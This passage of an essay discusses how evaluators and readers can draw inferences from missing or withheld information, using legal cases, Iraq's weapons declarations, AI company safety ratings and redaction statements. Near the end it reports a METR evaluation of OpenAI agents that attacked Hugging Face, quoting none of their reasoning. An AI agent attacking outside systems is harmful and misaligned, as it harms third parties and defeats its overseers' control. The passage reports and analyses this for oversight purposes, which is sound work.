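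The most damaging failure occurs when nobody can verify published results. A developer whose true result is 10 can then claim 90, so readers have little reason to believe any published result. Other developers gain little from telling the truth, so readers can infer little from their silence.

Even where these conditions nearly hold, unravelling tends to stop early. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. All the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as the argument predicts. But the unlabelled dressings still varied a lot in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once the law required labels, apparently because buyers had not assumed the worst about them. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021),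 Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin also found that players were not suspicious enough of people who withheld a number.

An evaluator can make a developer's refusal more informative by weakening some of the innocent explanations for it. If the evaluator lets the developer answer in confidence, trade secrets become a weaker reason to refuse. If it asks for the result of a named test on a named model version, and the law required the developer to run that test, the developer can't credibly claim to have nothing to report. A refusal under those conditions deserves more suspicion than a gap in a press release.

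### Adverse inference

In law, an adverse inference is the conclusion that missing information would have counted against the party who withheld it. The classic English case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. When the goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly. All the conditions for unravelling were met, because everyone knew the stones had existed, the goldsmith could easily have shown them, and the jury could have inspected them.

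In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), between Britain and Albania, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about the passage of its warships through the channel. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. The refusal was hard to interpret because a navy would probably protect its orders whether or not they were embarrassing.

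A refusal is evidence of bad news only to the extent that companies with bad news refuse more often. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a bad test result, and that developers with bad results refuse to share them 90% of the time. If developers with good results refuse 60% of the time on legal advice, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and a refusal raises the probability of a bad result to 27%. If they refuse only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 69%. The evaluator therefore needs to find out how often companies with good results refuse the same request.

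A change in what a company discloses is usually better evidence than a settled habit of secrecy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes one such change at xAI. A draft of the company's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. A general fear of lawsuits doesn't explain this well, because xAI had been willing to publish the numbers before. It may have dropped them because they had become inconvenient, or because it had concluded that they were badly chosen, in which case it could have removed them whatever Grok 4 scored. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate revision from a weakened commitment when a company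 gives no reasons for its changes. A dated note explaining the decision would have let readers weigh the two explanations.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them itself that summer and could later provide few records of this. It also denied until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. Inspectors compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could prove it had used or destroyed, and recorded the difference as "unaccounted for".

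In December 2002, under a new Security Council resolution, Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages that filled few of the gaps. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, gave the Council an example the following month. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

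The next day, in his State of the Union address, President George W. Bush listed quantities of missing material, complained that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying it, and concluded that Iraq was deceiving the world. In February, Colin Powell told the Security Council that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons agent. Blix was more careful, telling the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed, though he did not exclude the possibility.

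The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. A 2014 *New York Times* investigation reported that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions over several years, but that Iraq had made them all before 1991 and many were corroded. Some of the missing weapons had therefore existed, but they were not evidence of a working arsenal.

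The inspectors' records supported the conclusion that Iraq had not shown what became of the material. They also supported the charge that Iraq had failed in its duty to give a full account, which the Security Council had imposed whether or not any weapons remained. Iraq could not or would not prove that it had destroyed the weapons, and the mistake was to infer from this that it still had them. That inference is sound only if a disarmed Iraq would very probably have been able and willing to prove their destruction.

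Suppose an analyst gave a 50% chance that Iraq had kept a stockpile, and thought an armed Iraq would give an incomplete account 95% of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would do so only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9.5 and an incomplete account raises the probability of a stockpile to 90%. If a disarmed Iraq would do so 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2 and the probability rises only to 54%. The 80% figure now looks much closer to the truth. Officials who had destroyed weapons in secret, without proper records, could not document the destruction a decade later. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to remain uncertain about what he had. Because Iraq could not fully prove it had disarmed and had a reason to leave some doubt, the unravelling argument did not apply.

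Iraq's earlier lies justified a higher prior probability that it was hiding weapons. They didn't make the gaps in its accounts stronger evidence, because those gaps were likely whether or not it still had weapons. The inspections were more useful evidence. Between November 2002 and March 2003, Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections and found a few empty chemical warheads but no stockpile. An observer who took these results as proof of skilful hiding would have had to count both finding weapons and not finding them as evidence against Iraq. American analysts had made the same mistake with the satellite images that contradicted Curveball.

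An evaluator can read too much into a developer's missing records. If a developer can't produce logs from a training run two years ago, it has failed to show that the run was safe, and a regulator may penalise it for poor record-keeping. But logs are often missing at careless companies as well as dishonest ones, so their absence is weak evidence that anything dangerous happened.

### How public ratings score missing information

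Readers often meet silence after somebody has turned it into a number. Three public ratings of AI companies treat missing information quite differently.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a scale from A+ to F. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, with no fixed weights for the indicators within a category. Anthropic came first with a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with an F.

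The index has no rule for scoring a company's silence, so the experts decide. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework. In the category for such frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- and DeepSeek an F. The index attributes the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The experts were therefore willing to consider more than the missing document, but not equally for all three companies.

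The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some of its evidence avoids both problems, such as results from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that outsiders can run on a model. Other indicators reward disclosure directly, including one for answering the institute's survey.

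Five companies answered that survey, and they took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. There are at least two possible explanations. Companies with good practices may be keener to describe them, as the unravelling argument predicts, or the answers may have earned credit that silent companies could not get. Sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, which companies often keep internal, so a careful company that ignored the survey could easily lose marks there. The gap between fifth and sixth place was also only 0.01 points, with Z.ai on 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud on 0.87.

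xAI shows how hard it is to separate the two. It scored 1.17, a D, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It then stopped answering the survey, and its 2026 score fell to 0.65, an F. Its practices may have got worse, or the experts may simply have had less to credit. The 2026 edition also added indicators for military use and for major safety incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. Mistral gave a different reason for discounting its grade. It told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That might explain a low mark for some safeguards. It is a poor reason for leaving questions about whistleblowers unanswered.

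*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates only how much developers disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use the finished product. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, describes 100 indicators applied to 13 companies. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, and no point if it stays silent. The researchers judge whether a disclosure meets the indicator's definition, but they generally cannot check whether it is true. A developer could therefore earn the same point for a wrong energy-use figure as for a correct one.

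IBM scored 95 on this index, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index measures openness, so the gap doesn't mean that IBM's models are safer. A company could disclose that it had run no tests for a particular danger and deserve credit for saying so. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but companies could have disclosed as much as before and still scored lower, because the researchers had added indicators and made several others stricter. The 2025 average also included four companies that had not been scored before.

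SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues applied its method to 12 published safety frameworks, using 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a framework doesn't mention scores 0%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 would have scored just over 50%.

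The researchers looked only at the frameworks, partly because a research paper or a model's safety report might describe something the company did once and then abandoned. They took each framework at face value. As they acknowledge, this may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, and overrate one that makes impressive commitments and ignores them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a safety report despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company could get credit for setting a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model.

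| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | Summer 2026 | December 2025 | Online ratings updated in July 2026 |
| Score for missing information | Up to the experts | No point | 0% on that criterion |
| Checks on company claims | None on individual claims, though some evidence comes from outside tests | Whether the disclosure meets the definition | None, because raters take the text at face value |
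| What the score mainly measures | A mixture of safety, disclosure and promises | Disclosure | Promises |

SaferAI's published paper rates frameworks from 2025, including a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so its scores for Anthropic no longer describe what the company promises. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

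SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can rate companies differently without either being wrong. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's commitments were more explicit, while the institute ranks Google DeepMind higher overall. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on safety frameworks. The institute's own experts assign its grades, but they use SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

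Scoring silence as zero is a poor way to estimate a company's safety, for the same reason that missing paperwork was a poor way to estimate Iraq's arsenal. It makes more sense as an incentive to disclose. If raters gave silent companies an average score, every company with below-average practices would score higher by saying nothing. A zero penalizes silence, whereas the buyers of salad dressing were not suspicious of it. Raters could estimate safety more accurately and still encourage disclosure by publishing two numbers, a score for what they found and the share of indicators on which they found nothing. A company with 60% on half the indicators and no information on the rest would then look different from one with 30% on all of them.

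### Redaction statements

When a developer can remove confidential material from an evaluator's report, the evaluator can use a redaction statement to tell readers whether the missing parts would have changed the conclusions. At the top of its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

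OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Where OpenAI removed something, they tried to agree on wording to describe the gap. Readers can learn from the statement at the top whether METR thought OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe.

Readers can see several of the gaps in METR's published report. The private version, which went to OpenAI, contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the size of the transcripts and part of one agent's name. Marking these changes lets readers judge how far to trust each sentence. A paraphrase is good enough to show that an agent discussed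 the attack, but it is weaker evidence of the agent's motives, because judging those may depend on the exact words.

The summary statement is itself an unverified report, since its readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but it can still carry weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has removed important material without a description. Suppose also that the evaluator would write "nothing important" 20% of the time if the company had done this, through misjudgement or pressure, and 98% of the time if it hadn't. The statement then lowers the chance of an important hidden gap from 10% to about 2%. If pressure raised the 20% to 50%, the chance would fall only to about 5%. METR's admission that its relations with AI companies affected its judgement during redaction is a reason to use a figure above 20%, though outsiders can't say how much higher.

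If the company can also remove an unfavourable redaction statement, readers will see either a favourable statement or none. They will notice a missing statement only if the evaluator normally includes one, so evaluators should put a redaction statement in every report, even when the company removed nothing. This creates the conditions for unravelling on a small scale, because readers would know that the statement should exist and that there was no innocent reason to leave it out.

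A redaction statement also covers only material that the evaluator saw and could not publish. It doesn't cover documents that the company never handed over, which METR had to look for separately by tracing samples of the agents' messages. In the statement, the evaluator assesses only whether the removed material was important to its own conclusions. OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack were outside the scope of METR's work, so a removed passage about them could have been unimportant to METR but very important to a regulator.

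Evaluators may have to make many more of these judgements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how the company publishes and redacts its risk reports, and another on external review. US courts have a method that could make such judgements easier to check. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a government agency that withholds documents in a freedom of information case has usually had to list them and give a reason for each, and a judge can read the originals in private. An evaluator could publish the number of redactions, the length of each and the reason the company gave, then let a regulator or a second evaluator read the full text. That reader could disagree about what was important, but could not discover documents that neither of them had received. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report, a short code that changes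 if anyone alters a word. If the full text came out later, readers could confirm that it was the original and judge whether the redactions had mattered.
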